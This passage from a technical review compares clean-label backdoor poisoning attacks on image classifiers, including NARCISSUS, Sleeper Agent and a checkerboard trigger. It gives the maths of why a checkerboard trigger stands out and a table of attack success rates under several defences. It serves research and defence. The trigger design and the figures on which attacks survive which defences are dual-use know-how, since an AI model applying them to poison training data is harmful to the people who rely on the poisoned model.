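The results fit the theory but don't test each condition separately. The triggers differ in several ways at once, and the measured loss covers all classes, while the first condition concerns only the target class. The experiment with bare triggers is harder to reconcile with the theory. At 8/255, with 500 poisoned images, the model recognised 92% of triggers alone and 33% of triggers on photographs. Under the third condition, the poison should add about the same in both cases. Unless clean models also classify the bare trigger as an airplane, the condition fails there, however easy the shortcut is.

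The conditions are not necessary either. NARCISSUS does the reverse of the first condition by making target-class images easier for the surrogate to recognise, yet it still works on nearly every image when the attacker magnifies the trigger.

The checkerboard of Yang and colleagues has no computed hiding part either. They ask which pattern stands out most from the natural variation in photographs, and look for

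max over δ of δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ, with every entry of δ between −1 and 1

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together. Take two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Raising one and lowering the other gives 2/0.1, or 20. The two changes have the same ℓ∞ norm, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually rise and fall together, so the second is much more unusual. Extending the alternation over the whole image gives a checkerboard.

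Yang and colleagues prove that the checkerboard is the best pattern under a simple assumed model of photographs, in which each pixel resembles its four neighbours and all three colours change together. They rely on experiments, not proof, to show that a network will learn it. Besides the CIFAR-10 results, they report a success rate of over 83% with 520 poisoned images on 100 ImageNet classes, at a perturbation limit of 16/255. A distinctive enough shortcut can apparently account for most of an attack's success, though a strong texture may also help by slightly obscuring the picture.

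### How quickly the rates fall

Yu and colleagues also measured how the attacks perform when the victim uses a defence. All the attacks stay within 16/255, so the baseline is the lower column of the first comparison. The floor is again 10%.

| Attack | No defence | Stronger augmentation | Adversarial training | Private training | Frequency filter | Fine-tuning | Scale-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
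| Yu and colleagues | 93% | 40% | 15% | 12% | 28% | 13% | 32% |
| *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* | 75% | 25% | 14% | 14% | 20% | 10% | 31% |
| Invisible Poison | 73% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| Luo and colleagues | 70% | 28% | 10% | 14% | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% | 27% | 14% | 15% | 27% | 11% | 27% |
| Reflection | 54% | 20% | 13% | 13% | 37% | 13% | 16% |
| NARCISSUS | 50% | 23% | 13% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
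| Turner and colleagues | 23% | 17% | 13% | 12% | 12% | 11% | 9% |

Private training limits how much any one image can change the model and adds noise to each update. The frequency filter removes fine detail from images, fine-tuning continues training on images known to be clean, and Scale-Up is designed to detect triggered inputs. Most of these defences have drawbacks. Accuracy on clean images fell to between 75% and 78% with private training and to between 83% and 85% with adversarial training. Fine-tuning reduces accuracy less but requires a trusted set of clean images.

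Augmentation barely reduced accuracy, which stayed between 87% and 91%, and it doesn't require the victim to suspect an attack or own any clean data. It cut the success rate of Invisible Poison to 30% and that of Luo and colleagues' attack to 28%, or about 22% and 20% when counting only images from the nine classes outside the target. The only attack in the table that kept at least half of its undefended rate was Turner and colleagues', whose rate was already low.

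The undefended victim models had already trained with random flips and crops, so the defence here is a stronger kind of augmentation. It is hard to separate from ordinary training, because many people use strong augmentation just to make a model more accurate. Changed training settings had a similar effect on Sleeper Agent when Jin and colleagues retrained it.

The table doesn't show how attacks perform when the attacker may make changes larger than 16/255. NARCISSUS starts here at 50% because Yu and colleagues don't allow trigger magnification, and a magnified trigger might survive stronger augmentation much better. Luo and colleagues' own test suggests the same, since augmentation barely lowered their success rate, but they allowed changes of 25/255 and their victim fine-tuned an existing model for a single pass.
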